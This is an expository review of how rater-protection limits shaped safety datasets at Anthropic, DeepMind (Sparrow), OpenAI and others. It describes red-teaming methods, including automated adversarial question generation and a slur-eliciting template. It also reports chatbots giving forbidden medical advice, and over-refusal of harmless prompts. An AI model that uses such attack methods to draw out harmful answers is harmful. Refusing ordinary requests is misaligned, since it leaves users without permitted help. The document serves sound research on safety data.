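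Testing the model on the same labelled data won't reveal the problem. If a classifier caught 95% of the mild and moderate passages and none of the severe ones, it would catch about 93% of the labelled passages but only 76% of those in the original queue. To detect this, the developer needs a test set that includes severe cases, which someone also has to read.

It is hard to tell from published datasets how much raters skip. In *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), 637 people judged how harmful they found pictures from image generators. Raters first saw only the prompt, then chose whether to reveal the picture or skip it. They gave 31,980 responses, about 50 each, which is roughly how many pictures each was assigned, suggesting that they skipped very few.

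The researchers' quality check may have removed the raters who skipped the most pictures. Each rater received 55 pictures, including five harmless ones that tested attention. The researchers marked anyone with fewer than 45 annotations as low quality and left them out of the main results. If skipped pictures didn't count as annotations, a rater who skipped eleven would have had all their other answers excluded too. Projects that offer a skip button should record skips separately so that they don't mistake distress for carelessness.

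### Budgets, share caps and lost suppliers

A data budget is the easiest of these limits to trace, because the developer chooses the number and can publish it. DeepMind set such budgets for some of Sparrow's rules. If a developer fills a budget of 200 threats by picking at random from all the threats it has, the sample is small but still includes severe ones in the right proportion. When raters skip items, the remaining sample may not keep that proportion.

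A cap on the harmful share of a batch can leave rare harms with few examples, because all harm categories count toward the same limit. In a dataset of 10,000 items with a 30% cap, at most 3,000 can be harmful. If self-harm makes up 2% of the available harmful material and the developer fills all 3,000 places in proportion, the dataset will contain only 60 self-harm examples. The developer can include more by reserving places for rare categories or by collecting more items overall.

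Share caps also tend to limit blatant abuse more than veiled abuse. For example, a coded insult that the classifier scored at 0.4 didn't count toward the cap Goyal and colleagues used, so the dataset could include any number of such insults. A dataset collected this way may have too few open threats and slurs but plenty of veiled abuse.

Losing a supplier can stop labelling for whole categories of harm. When Sama withdrew, OpenAI lost its labellers for every category at once. If a developer uses a different contractor for each category, one withdrawal could stop work on just one of them. New raters can replace those who leave, but they may apply the instructions differently, which would make their labels hard to combine with the earlier ones.

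### What Anthropic's red teamers chose to write about

Red teamers who choose their own topics don't need to skip anything, since they can avoid raising subjects they dislike. The best-documented example is the dataset of 38,961 attacks that Ganguli and colleagues collected at Anthropic between November 2021 and June 2022. The instructions let red teamers choose topics according to their own tolerance for risk.

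To find out what the attacks were about, the researchers took a random sample of 1,000 conversations. Half were with a model that had only been prompted to behave well, and half with one that Anthropic had also trained to be harmless. Three reviewers read each conversation, and each could give it up to two of 20 topic tags. The five most common tags were discrimination and injustice, hate speech and offensive language, violence and incitement, non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying, and bullying and harassment. Less common tags included child abuse, self-harm, sexual exploitation and human trafficking, terrorism and organised crime, and animal abuse.

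This imbalance probably carried over into training. Anthropic trained a reward model for harmlessness on the red teamers' choices between replies, taken from 17,739 attacks on its largest prompted model, so the reward model presumably learned much more about insults than about self-harm. Anthropic then used it to help make its other models safer.

A rare topic in a large dataset can still have a useful number of examples. If a tag appeared on 10 of the 1,000 sampled conversations, the whole dataset would contain about 390 such conversations (95% range roughly 190 to 720). Red teamers reported success in about 35% of attacks overall, and at that rate the model would have misbehaved in about 135 of the 390. That might be enough examples to notice a weakness, but it's not many for teaching a reward model to tell a dangerous answer about self-harm from a helpful one.

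### Was it distress?

The rare topics include some of the most upsetting ones, as we would expect if red teamers were protecting themselves. But the paper doesn't attribute the imbalance to well-being, and other explanations fit at least as well.

The task itself is the most obvious other reason that red teamers may have attempted some harms more than others. The words "obnoxious" and "offensive" in Anthropic's instructions suggest insults more than terrorism, and the example topics may also have steered people toward particular subjects. Red teamers overlooked some subjects for reasons unrelated to distress. The researchers found no attacks on the models' ability to write code, even though the models had trained partly on Python and asking for a program that takes down a website upsets hardly anyone. Ganguli and colleagues think they could have mentioned such attacks in the instructions,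 which they had kept open-ended to encourage creativity.

Another explanation is that about 50 people wrote most of the data. They averaged over 620 attacks each, while everyone else averaged fewer than 30. One prolific person's preferences could therefore outweigh those of twenty others.

Pay probably increased this effect. Most red teamers earned a fixed amount, between $7.50 and $9.50, for every five conversations, so they had a reason to work fast. Some reused a template that asked for a term that insults a given group and starts with a given letter. With 20 groups and 26 letters, this template yields 520 attacks, more than 1% of the dataset, all counted as offensive language. Convincing conversations about trafficking are much harder to mass-produce.

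The tags may also exaggerate the difference. A racist insult can fall under both discrimination and hate speech, so one conversation can count toward two of the common tags. And if reviewers used the previews to skip the most disturbing conversations, the tagged sample would underrepresent their topics.

Distress doesn't explain some of the pattern very well, since violence was one of the most common topics even though many people find it upsetting. Distress may still have contributed, especially for self-harm and child abuse, but the tags can't establish how much. The dataset is good evidence that free choice produces uneven coverage, but it only weakly supports distress as the cause.

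Researchers could use the published data to test whether the most prolific workers explain why self-harm is rare, since the data identify each red teamer by number and include their short descriptions of what they were trying to do in most attacks. If self-harm remained rare after giving every red teamer equal weight, the 50 busiest people couldn't be the main reason. It would take an experiment to tell whether red teamers avoid the topic because it distresses them or because they don't think of it. One group could choose topics freely, while another received random topics and could refuse any of them without losing pay. If people readily accepted self-harm as a topic but seldom chose it themselves, the developer could improve coverage just by suggesting it.

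People who are free to choose their topics sometimes choose difficult ones. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues describe how Tattle's contributors, who were writing Hindi prompts to test language models, collectively chose sex-related crimes as their second topic, after hate, and argued for widening it to sexual violence in general. Many of them had experienced such harms or worked closely with victims, and they had access to trauma-informed counselling. Anthropic's red teamers were mostly anonymous crowdworkers paid by the task, so it isn't surprising that they chose differently.

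### Small pools of raters

Good protection is easier to provide for a few people than for hundreds. Anthropic limited its review task to a small group of freelancers partly for this reason. But a small group speaks few languages and has a narrow range of experience.

Exposure limits worsen the shortage of labeled data in languages with few raters. Suppose a project has 60 English-speaking raters and three who speak Hindi, each text needs labels from three raters, and each rater may read at most 200 texts a week. In ten weeks, the project can label 40,000 English texts but only 2,000 Hindi ones. If one Hindi speaker declines to read about suicide, no Hindi text on that subject can get three labels.

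*Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) reviewed 135 hate speech datasets in 36 languages. English had by far the most datasets, followed by Italian and German. When only some of a dataset's raters labelled each text, the full group ranged from three to 50 people. Only nine of the dataset papers discussed the well-being of raters, participants or researchers, so protection is unlikely to explain most of the small groups. Researchers often prefer a small group because it's easier to train and gives more consistent labels.

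It is unclear from the survey how well these groups represent the people whom hate speech targets, because 78 of the datasets have no demographic information about their raters. Another gap, unrelated to protection, comes from the keyword searches that researchers used to find at least some of the material for 73 of the datasets. These searches tend to miss hate in coded language, such as antisemitic conspiracy theories without slurs.

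*DisaBench*, which tests how models treat disabled people, illustrates what a very small group of raters can miss. Kim and colleagues had four main raters, whose experience of disability covered mobility, neurodiversity, mental health and low vision, but the test also covers hearing and speech. If one of the four handed over a distressing category, there might be nobody with similar experience to take it on.

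The image study by Rastogi and colleagues suggests how much the choice of raters matters. The researchers simulated panels of five by repeatedly drawing responses either from one ethnic group or from everyone else. Panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters would each likely flag 24 to 28 images as biased or stereotyped that the comparison panels would pass as safe. That is about 5 or 6% of the 450 images in this category, so a developer that used only one panel could miss a noticeable number of harmful images.

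The group of 637 was fairly diverse, but it left some people out, and protecting raters was one reason. The researchers recruited only people who had agreed in advance to take part in studies with harmful content. Raters also had to be fluent in English and live in the United States or the United Kingdom. Asking for consent in advance was right, but people who had declined such studies may be more sensitive to the images, and their judgements are missing. The researchers could have offered them a text-only version or a few milder images, though this wouldn't have captured their views on the worst ones.

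### Images that the law keeps out

The law keeps child sexual abuse imagery out of ordinary datasets, however well a developer protects its raters. The United Kingdom's ban includes AI-generated images, so a developer breaks the law if its image generator produces such imagery during a test. British law also bans possession of any item that contains advice on sexually abusing children, which could include a chatbot's written answer.

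In November 2025, Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, proposed the UK's exception for authorised testing, a "technology testing defence", in his *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025). The proposal covered tests for child abuse material, extreme pornography and intimate images shared without consent. It became part of the Crime and Policing Act, which received royal assent on 29 April 2026.

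According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the defence depends on ministers permitting relevant organisations to test. Ministers could, for example, let an organisation possess a model adapted to produce child abuse images to find out what the model can do. A developer without such permission can't rely on the defence, even if it has good intentions and careful procedures.

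Only some parts of the Act took effect on 29 June, as the law firm DWF (2026) explained in a briefing for police forces. In August, the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still listed the new offences of making or possessing such image generators as not in force. It is unclear whether the testing defence has taken effect since then. Before starting a test in late 2026, a developer should therefore confirm that the defence is in force and that its permission covers the test.

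Legal permission would also create a new exposure problem. Someone may have to look at the results, which could include some of the most disturbing images any rater sees. Until such permission exists, the law is enough to explain why ordinary safety datasets have no such images, so developers shouldn't attribute this gap to rater protections.

### Category counts in recent datasets

Some newer projects avoid the imbalance in Anthropic's data by deciding in advance how many examples each category should have. The table compares three of them with Anthropic's dataset. The study of Tattle's 2024 work appeared in 2026.

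| Source | Size | Examples per category | How topics were chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | 38,961 attacks | Very uneven in a tagged sample | Red teamers chose freely |
| Rastogi and colleagues | 1,000 prompts with images | 450 bias, 300 sexually explicit, 250 violent | Researchers set targets |
| Kim and colleagues | 175 prompts | 10 to 32 in each of 12 categories | Researchers set a minimum of 10 |
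| Chandhiramowuli and colleagues | 2,000 prompts planned | Two of 12 hazards | Tattle chose one, contributors the other |

The Hindi project left out ten of the twelve hazards in the larger safety test it belonged to, including suicide and self-harm, because its funder had commissioned a pilot on only two. Someone who saw only the finished dataset could easily assume, wrongly, that the other hazards were left out to protect raters.

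Setting a minimum number of examples for each category prevents empty categories, but ten examples is a small sample. If a model gives harmful answers to two of ten prompts, its true failure rate on similar prompts could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. *DisaBench* can therefore show that a model has a problem in one of its smaller categories, but can't measure precisely how common the problem is.

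Researchers also can't meet a target with material that nobody has collected. Rastogi and colleagues took their images from a public contest in which people used innocent-looking prompts to try to get harmful pictures from image generators. They aimed for 50 images for each combination of harm and topic, but some rare combinations may not have existed in the contest data. In the final set, 185 prompts contained terms related to gender, while only ten contained terms related to disability. The contestants' choices therefore still affected what the dataset covered, even though the researchers had planned its totals for each type of harm.

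A dataset can also meet its planned totals but contain few clear-cut cases. In the contest data, the person who submitted the image and all five trained reviewers agreed that 2,308 of 5,219 images were unsafe, or 44%. They agreed that an image was unsafe for only 55 of the 1,000 images in the new dataset. Rastogi and colleagues had favoured images that people disagreed about because they wanted to study differences of opinion. But a developer that used the 250 violent images to train a safety classifier could end up with few that everyone considers unsafe.

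## DeepMind's Sparrow: less data for some harms, and what followed

Most projects that protect their raters never report whether doing so made the finished model worse, but Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind did, at least tentatively. They collected less data for some of Sparrow's rules out of concern for raters. They then found that training hadn't improved the model on five rules, and named the shortage of data as one possible reason.

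DeepMind announced Sparrow on 22 September 2022, about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. DeepMind's announcement, *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022), described it as a research model and proof of concept. Sparrow could chat, answer questions and look up evidence on Google. Geoffrey Irving, a DeepMind safety researcher, said it wasn't ready to be deployed, according to VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot*. We therefore know about its failures from paid raters who were trying to cause them.

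### Twenty-three rules

DeepMind wrote 23 short rules and asked raters about each one separately, rather than asking only whether a reply was harmful, which would have left raters to decide what counts as harm. Some rules ban harmful language, such as threats, insults, stereotypes, sexual aggression and microaggressions (everyday slights against members of a group). Others ban giving specific medical, legal or financial advice, or pretending to be human, for instance by claiming to have feelings. The rest cover ordinary quality, such as staying on topic. DeepMind based the rules on research into language harms and on conversations with experts, but called them preliminary and said a better set would need input from the people affected.

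Raters have to do very different things to test different rules. A rater can try to make the model claim feelings by asking whether it gets lonely at night, but to make it sexually aggressive, the rater has to steer the conversation towards sexual aggression, often by writing some of it.

DeepMind trained the rule reward model on raters' judgements of more than 14,000 conversations. It used one model for all 23 rules, rather than a separate classifier for each, and the model takes the text of a rule and the conversation as input. What it learns about insults can therefore help it recognise threats, so a rule with few examples of its own doesn't depend entirely on them.

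DeepMind then used the rule reward model to choose among eight draft replies from Sparrow and to train Sparrow with reinforcement learning. It also repeated the cycle, with raters probing newer versions of Sparrow to expand the dataset. As Sparrow breaks fewer rules, examples of violations become harder to collect. If a model breaks a rule in 24% of probing conversations, a rater needs about four conversations to produce one violation, compared with about twelve if the rate is 8%.

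### A budget that starts low

For the harm rules, DeepMind let raters skip tasks freely and set strict initial limits on the amount of work for each harm and each rater. It raised the limits only if raters reported no effect on their well-being.

This is more cautious than starting at full volume and cutting back after complaints, because few people have been exposed if the work turns out to be harmful. It also takes longer. Suppose a project allows 50 conversations about a harm in the first week and doubles the weekly budget after each reassuring survey. After four weeks it has 750 conversations. A rule added two weeks late has only 150 by then, even if no rater complains.

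DeepMind turned to the harm rules later than to some of the others, so those rules would probably have ended up with less data even if nobody had worried about the raters. We therefore can't determine from the final counts how much the budgets alone reduced the data. The well-being surveys brought few complaints, which makes it more plausible that the late start mattered.

### Why 37 examples is worse than 284 ratings

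The rule against claiming feelings or emotions received 4,302 ratings. The rule against threats received 517 and the rule against sexual aggression 284. Raters judged that the model had broken the feelings rule in about 41% of cases, and the sexual aggression rule in about 13%. Multiplying ratings by violation rates gives an estimate of how many broken-rule examples the reward model could learn from:

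4,302 × 0.41 ≈ 1,764 claims of feelings

284 × 0.13 ≈ 37 cases of sexual aggression

The feelings rule had about 15 times as many ratings as the sexual aggression rule, but 48 times as many violations. The gap in violations matters more because conversations without sexual aggression are easy to find, including among the thousands that raters held about other rules, while examples of the model being sexually aggressive are scarce. Those few examples have to cover everything from a crude remark to a description of assault.

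A simplified calculation shows how much the scarcer kind of example limits learning. Suppose a classifier compares how often some feature, such as a particular type of phrase, appears in conversations that break the rule and in those that keep it. If the feature varies equally within both sets, the uncertainty in that comparison is proportional to

√(1/b + 1/k)

where b is the number of conversations that break the rule and k the number that keep it. For sexual aggression, b is about 37 and k about 247. Doubling the conversations that keep the rule would reduce the uncertainty by only 3%. Doubling those that break it would reduce it by 25%, even though this would add just 37 conversations instead of 247.

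The developer also has to hold back some examples to test the reward model. If it reserves a fifth of the 37, about 30 remain for training and seven for testing. Each additional miss among those seven would lower the measured detection rate by 14 percentage points, so the test could hardly distinguish a good reward model from a mediocre one.

Harmless examples are still necessary, but a project can collect them without upsetting anyone. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) describes a reward model that was trained only on red-teaming questions and rated answers to ordinary, safe instructions as harmful. A second version, also trained on examples of helpful conversation, didn't make this mistake.

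Increasing the number of ratings to 4,302 would have closed only part of the gap. At the same 13% violation rate, DeepMind would have had about 559 examples of sexual aggression, still less than a third of the 1,764 for feelings. Matching that number would have taken around 13,600 conversations in which someone tried to provoke sexual aggression. The rest of the gap exists because the model broke this rule less readily, which is desirable but leaves fewer examples for training.

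### What improved and what did not

After Sparrow was trained, raters could trick it into breaking a rule in 8% of attempts. The original dialogue model broke the rules roughly three times as often, so the training worked overall.

The results differed greatly between rules. Glaese and colleagues found no improvement on five of them: the rules against stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. An overall average of 8% can include much higher violation rates for some rules. For example, if raters probed all the rules equally often, rates of 5% on 18 rules and 19% on the other five would average 8%.

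Results for individual rules are also much less certain than the average across rules, especially for rules that the original model seldom broke. If training really reduced violations of such a rule from 6% to 2%, and raters probed each model 50 times, there would be about a 22% chance of seeing no improvement. With 23 rules, a few disappointing results could easily be due to chance.

Chance is a less satisfying explanation for which five rules failed, since two concern professional advice and three concern demeaning language. Glaese and colleagues suggested three causes. Sparrow could find search results that appeared to support a bad answer. They had collected less data for some of these rules to protect raters' well-being. The raters whose preferences trained the model to be helpful weren't familiar with the rules, so they may have preferred replies that broke them.

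### Did the missing data cause the failures?

If a shortage of data were the main cause, the rules with the fewest ratings should have done worst. The available counts don't fit this well:

| Rule | Ratings | Named as showing no improvement |
|---|---|---|
| No feelings or emotions | 4,302 | No |
| No medical advice | 1,168 | Yes |
| No legal advice | 1,022 | Yes |
| No threats | 517 | No |
| No sexual aggression | 284 | No |

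Medical and legal advice each had about twice as many ratings as threats and about four times as many as sexual aggression. They also had more ratings than several of the helpfulness rules. Yet medical and legal advice are on the list of failures, while threats and sexual aggression aren't.

That comparison is strong evidence against the claim that less data means no improvement, but weaker evidence that Sparrow handled threats and sexual aggression well. A chatbot seldom threatens people even when a user pushes it, so there was less room to improve, and a small number of probes would miss rare but serious failures. The rules also differ in difficulty. A language model's pretraining data already contains many threats, and most are easy to recognise. Microaggressions depend on who is speaking and what the words imply, so the reward model may need many more examples to learn that rule equally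 well.

For medical and legal advice, the other two explanations are more convincing. If a user asks how much ibuprofen to take with a blood pressure drug, Sparrow might search Google and quote a dose from a health website. A preference rater might pick this clear, sourced answer over a vaguer reply that recommends a pharmacist, even though the rule requires something closer to the vaguer reply. More probing data would train the rule reward model to detect the violation, but the preference reward model would still score the answer with the dose higher.

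The scoring formula could make this conflict worse. When Sparrow chooses between drafts, it multiplies the helpfulness score by the geometric mean of the rule scores. If all 23 rules enter that mean, one badly broken rule has little effect. Suppose two replies score the same on 22 rules, but on the rule against medical advice one scores 0.95 and the other 0.05. The penalty for the second reply is

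(0.05 / 0.95)^(1/23) ≈ 0.88

So the reply with the dose loses only 12% of its total score. If the safe reply has a helpfulness score of 0.50, the reply with the dose ranks higher once its helpfulness exceeds about 0.57. The user then still gets the medical advice, even though the rule reward model detects the violation almost perfectly. Averaging the rule scores during reinforcement learning reduces the effect of a single violation in much the same way.

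This dilution applies equally to every rule, but it matters most where breaking the rule makes a reply more attractive. A confident answer to a medical question scores well on preference but poorly on the rule, while threats tend to score poorly on both because people generally dislike being threatened.

Meta had similar trouble with advice in a model trained on far more safety data. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that its chatbot had relatively more violations for unqualified advice than for the other two categories tested, although the rate was still low. This was partly because the chatbot sometimes left out a disclaimer, such as a statement that it wasn't a professional. It answered these prompts without Sparrow's search system, so misleading search results can't be the whole explanation for bad advice. Advice may also be a hard category, because users want what the rule forbids.

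Well-being is also an odd reason for having little data on legal advice, since asking a chatbot how to break a lease upsets hardly anyone. A developer that applies the same strict limit on data collection to all its harm rules may lose data on subjects that raters could handle without difficulty. DeepMind could probably have collected more data on these two rules at little risk to anyone.

The shortage of data is a more plausible explanation for the results on stereotypes, microaggressions and insults, which can hurt the raters who provoke and read them. Search may also have contributed to the result on stereotypes, since a user who asks why some nationality drives badly can lead Sparrow to web pages that accept the premise. Search seems less likely to have made the model insult someone. The remaining explanations for insults are too little data, preference raters who didn't mind or even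 enjoyed a rude joke, and chance. The published results can't separate these explanations.

DeepMind limited data collection partly to protect raters, and some rules ended up with very few examples of the behaviour they ban. That may have weakened the model on demeaning language, but it probably wasn't the main reason Sparrow kept giving medical and legal advice.

### An experiment that would settle it

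DeepMind didn't vary the amount of data for one rule while keeping everything else the same. The most humane way to do this would be to remove data for a rule whose examples don't distress anyone. DeepMind had about 1,764 examples of Sparrow claiming feelings. A researcher could train one version of the rule reward model on all of them and others on random subsets of 600, 150 and 37, with proportionally fewer examples of Sparrow following that rule. The data for the other 22 rules, the preference data, the search system and the amount of training would stay fixed.

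The researcher would then train a separate copy of Sparrow on each version, and raters who didn't know which copy they were talking to would try to make it claim feelings. If the copy trained on 37 examples did as well as the copy trained on 1,764, a shortage on that scale wouldn't be enough to prevent improvement, at least for an easy rule. If the 37-example copy did no better than the original model, the explanation based on rater protection would look much stronger. The researcher should repeat the smallest conditions with several random subsets, because 37 examples might include or omit an important type of violation by chance.

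The final probing needs about 430 conversations with each copy to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a violation rate of 10% from one of 5%. That is merely expensive for the rule about feelings, but comparing four copies on the rule about sexual aggression would mean asking people to hold more than 1,700 of these conversations, six times the number of ratings DeepMind collected for that rule.

Testing the other two explanations would take a second experiment on medical advice, where collecting more data is relatively painless. The experiment could have eight versions, combining a small or large dataset, search on or off, and preference raters who had or hadn't read the rule. If extra data helped only when the preference raters knew the rule, the failure would come mostly from the conflict between the two reward models. This design could also show whether two causes reinforce each other,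 which testing them one at a time would miss.

Researchers have run parts of such experiments on other models. For *Llama 2*, Meta kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and trained six versions with between 0% and 100% of roughly 100,000 safety examples. Average safety scores rose as the amount grew, and the worst answers gradually disappeared. But the scores came from Meta's own safety reward model, so they would miss any type of harm that model failed to recognise. Meta also varied the total amount of safety data, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a project has plenty of data on fraud and very little on suicide.

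*Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) does break results down by category. The researchers tuned a model on either 200 or 500 safe examples. With the larger set, the reported percentage of safe answers fell from 36.8% to 15.5% for copyright and from 38.2% to 28.7% for discrimination, but rose slightly for physical harm, from 16.5% to 17.5%. The answers also became more informative in most categories, so the model may have learned to answer more fully, including when it shouldn't. This comparison also changed the total number of examples rather than the number for one category, but it gives reason to doubt that more examples always help or that they help every category equally.

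It is still unclear how much a rule depends on its own examples. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) trained three language models with direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model to favour the better answer in each pair without a separate reward model. Training on a single domain, such as cybercrime, physical harm or toxicity, improved safety in general. If Sparrow's rules worked similarly, data on insults and threats would have partly made up for the lack of data on sexual aggression, and the figure of 37 would overstate the shortage.

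*The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024) gives more support to matching training examples to the type of harm. It distinguishes global harms, which people recognise as harmful almost anywhere, from local ones, which depend on a particular culture or history. Training only on local examples generally improved safety more on local harms. But in one setup it gave the lowest level of harmful output overall, with a relative change of 71.1%, so the model evidently learned something about global harms from local examples. The researchers said further work was needed to identify which examples matter. Knowing this would help a project with strict exposure limits more than knowing how many examples to collect.

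The quality of the examples may matter too. Guan and colleagues found that their method improved with more data, and worked better with filtered pairs in which the safe and unsafe answers contrasted clearly. They compared the full range of dataset sizes only on a small model, and trained it just once on each of the larger datasets. Still, if a few hundred well-chosen pairs can replace a larger unfiltered set, a project could ask raters to read less about the worst subjects without weakening the model.

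An experiment on Sparrow would also have to measure how often the model refuses harmless requests, because a model that refused every question about medicine would never break the rule against medical advice. In Meta's experiment, false refusals became more common as safety data increased. They remained rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05%, but were much more common on 210 prompts that only looked dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* also found exaggerated caution in models trained on too much safety data. Under a rule about self-harm, an overly cautious model could turn away someone who asks how to help a suicidal friend.

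Finally, the researcher should test the model that people will use. Safety training by Guan and colleagues cut the average success rate of one standard attack from 41% to 3%, but further training on harmless instructions raised it to 44%. The same further training raised the rate to 74% in the original models, so the safety training still made a large difference. A developer who saw only the final 44% might blame a shortage of safety examples and ask raters to produce more, even though the later training caused the increase.

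## Using models in place of human raters

A developer that lacks examples of a distressing harm can have a model write them. Models can also probe other models, judge the answers and choose which items people read. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic each published methods of this kind in 2022, and none of the methods removed people from the work completely.

### Letting a classifier choose what people read

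A developer can train a classifier on a first batch of human labels and then let it label every item it is confident about, so that people read only the rest. Suppose a queue holds 10,000 messages, 1,000 of them harmful, and the classifier is confident about 9,000, including 700 of the harmful ones. People then read only the remaining 1,000 messages, 300 of them harmful. This spares them 700 harmful messages, but they won't catch the classifier's confident mistakes unless they also check a random sample of the messages it labelled.

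OpenAI used a classifier mainly to find rare harms. In each round of their active learning experiment, Markov and colleagues scored 500,000 items and sent about 2,000 of them to people. The table converts the published percentages into a batch of that size.

| Category | Harmful items if chosen at random | Harmful items if chosen with the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | 5 | 48 |
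| Graphic violence | 5 | 85 |
| Self-harm | 2 | 37 |
| Hateful threats | 1 | 13 |
| Harassment | 11 | 128 |

Labeling messages selected with a classifier's help is much harder on raters each day because the harmful messages are concentrated into far fewer hours, but random selection would expose raters to more harm in total. To find 37 self-harm messages through random selection, they would have to read about 41,000 messages, roughly 1,400 of them harmful. With the classifier's help, they read 2,000, about 800 of them harmful. The classifier therefore reduces the number of harmful messages raters must read to find the same number of self-harm examples by over 40%.

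Quality checks also expose auditors to harmful content, in a more concentrated form. For each category, OpenAI's auditors reviewed ten items that raters had labelled as harmful and ten that the classifier scored as probably harmful.

### Models that write the probing questions

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) automated adversarial probing of a DeepMind chatbot in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, seven months before DeepMind announced a later chatbot, Sparrow. One model wrote questions, the chatbot answered them, and a classifier marked the offensive answers. The model writing the questions was given only the start of a numbered list of questions to ask someone. It produced 500,000 questions, and the chatbot gave offensive answers to 18,444 of them (3.7%).

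Nobody had to write abusive messages to get these failures or read the hundreds of thousands of harmless answers. People do have to read some of the flagged answers, because classifiers make mistakes. At 200 a week, the limit that the *HarmPot* project set for its raters, one person would need 92 weeks to read all 18,444, so a developer would check only a sample. The method also relied on earlier human exposure, because the classifier was trained on conversations in which paid people tried to make chatbots say offensive things.

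Perez and colleagues also trained the question writer with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the chatbot gave offensive answers. In the most aggressive version, over 40% of questions drew such answers, but the model kept repeating one successful idea, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". With a stronger penalty for departing from its original writing style, the model produced questions about as varied, and about as hard for the chatbot, as those written by paid people.

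The researchers measured variety mainly by how many phrases the questions shared, so two differently worded questions about the same subject would count as varied. About 36% of the human questions were offensive in themselves, compared with at most 19% of the model's. Perez and colleagues concluded that people and models find different failures and recommended using both.

### Judging answers against written principles

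In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used a model instead of human raters to judge which of two answers is more harmful. In the first stage of Anthropic's method, a model trained only to be helpful responds to a prompt meant to provoke a harmful answer. The researchers then instruct it to criticise its answer according to a written principle and rewrite the answer. It does this four times, with a randomly chosen principle each time, and the rewritten answers become training examples for a new model.

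In the second stage, the new model writes two answers to each prompt. A feedback model receives both answers and one of 16 principles, such as a request to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". It estimates the probability that each answer is better. These estimates replace human harm labels in training the reward model, and reinforcement learning then proceeds as usual.

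The feedback model made 182,831 comparisons, which would have taken one rater about 914 weeks at 200 judgements a week. Whenever the developer wants to change a rule, it can rewrite the principle and run the comparisons again instead of asking people to read another set of harmful answers.

People still contributed a good deal. They had written 42,496 of the prompts in earlier red-teaming work, mostly on subjects they chose. A model wrote the other 140,335 after seeing examples, so its prompts probably repeated some of the imbalance between topics that Ganguli and colleagues had found. People also labelled which answers were more helpful and tested the finished models for harmlessness in 8,135 comparisons, writing the user's side of each conversation.

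In those tests, crowdworkers judged the new models less harmful than models trained on human harm labels. Part of the advantage may come from a change in instructions. Crowdworkers in the tests were told to prefer an answer that explained its objections over an evasive one, whereas the instructions for the older human labels had probably rewarded evasion. The result still shows that a model can take over most of this judging without an obvious loss of safety. With too much training, though, the models became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to hostile prompts.

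### Writing examples of rare harms

Markov and colleagues had trouble finding any public dataset on self-harm or graphic violence, so they used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to write the first examples. To keep the examples from being too similar, they filled a template with random details, such as the narrator's age, the type of text and a word that had to appear. People then labelled the examples.

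When a model writes the harmful examples, people still have to read them to check the labels. The team tried to avoid this by assuming that each generated text matched the request that produced it. They generated twice as many examples as they had human labels, and adding these unchecked examples made the classifier worse. But they already had a large, carefully labelled dataset, and a project with almost no data might still gain from unchecked examples.

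It is unclear how much checked synthetic text can help with the most distressing categories. The synthetic examples barely helped OpenAI's classifier with self-harm, and they lowered its score for graphic violence from 0.165 to 0.093. But the team seems to have designed them mainly to stop false alarms about hate, so this wasn't a fair test of synthetic text written about self-harm.

Unlabelled text helped more in that case. The team added 100,000 unlabelled user messages and penalised the classifier during training when its internal representations of them differed from those of the public examples. The score for graphic violence rose from 0.165 to 0.453, compared with 0.443 for ordinary training with the synthetic examples and 60,000 labelled user messages added. For self-harm, the method raised the score to 0.281, less than half of what labelled messages achieved. A project could therefore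 try this method first and have raters read messages only in the categories where it falls short.

Later projects have often used models to write the safe examples in their data. *Aegis2.0* (2025) contained too few refusals because the model that answered its harmful prompts often complied, so its researchers generated 5,200 prompts paired with refusals or redirections. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) turned web texts that a classifier had scored as seriously harmful into dialogues in which an assistant declines to help. This spares people from writing thousands of careful replies, but a safety classifier also needs harmful examples.

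A model can also write harmful prompts, and it can cover every category on a list without tiring or avoiding a subject. In *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), the model Grok 3 wrote scenarios set in particular African countries, in ten harm categories, then wrote two safe and two unsafe prompts for each scenario. The team chose this method partly to reduce people's exposure to harmful content. Three native speakers of each of the ten languages still had to label about 2,000 prompts each, roughly 1,000 of them unsafe, and reviewers also checked the translations. The project gave its raters safety training, extra time, optional breaks and access to support.

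In nine of the languages, reviewers judged about 99% or more of the scenarios plausible and culturally authentic. In Wolof, the only language from a mainly French-speaking setting, they judged about 85% plausible and about 86% culturally authentic. Without local reviewers, the project would have kept many poor Wolof scenarios and had no reason to suspect them.

Using models to rewrite real messages can also change how severe the messages are. *VEILED-SH* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2026) tests how chatbots respond to indirect expressions of suicide and self-harm, and it used models to adapt many of its source texts for settings such as a counselling chat. These models had passed an automatic check that allowed at most 5% of rewrites to change the severity, but when two of the researchers read a sample, they put the failure rate at 10.1%. A failed rewrite might turn vague distress into a crisis,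 or hide a crisis that was in the original.

### Who still reads harmful material

Anthropic still relies on people for every kind of work that models can partly do. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, crowdworkers choose between answers, evaluate safety and carry out adversarial testing. Anthropic's procurement contracts require the platforms that supply these workers to follow its "crowd worker wellness standards". The card doesn't list the standards where it mentions them, so a reader can't tell whether they include exposure limits, paid breaks or a right to skip tasks. Ganguli and colleagues were more open in 2022, when they published their reviewers' ratings of ten feelings.

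Roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges on Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, or around 2,700 each, according to the company's own risk report, cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models, and some did red teaming. The figures cover all kinds of feedback, much of which may have been about harmless subjects.

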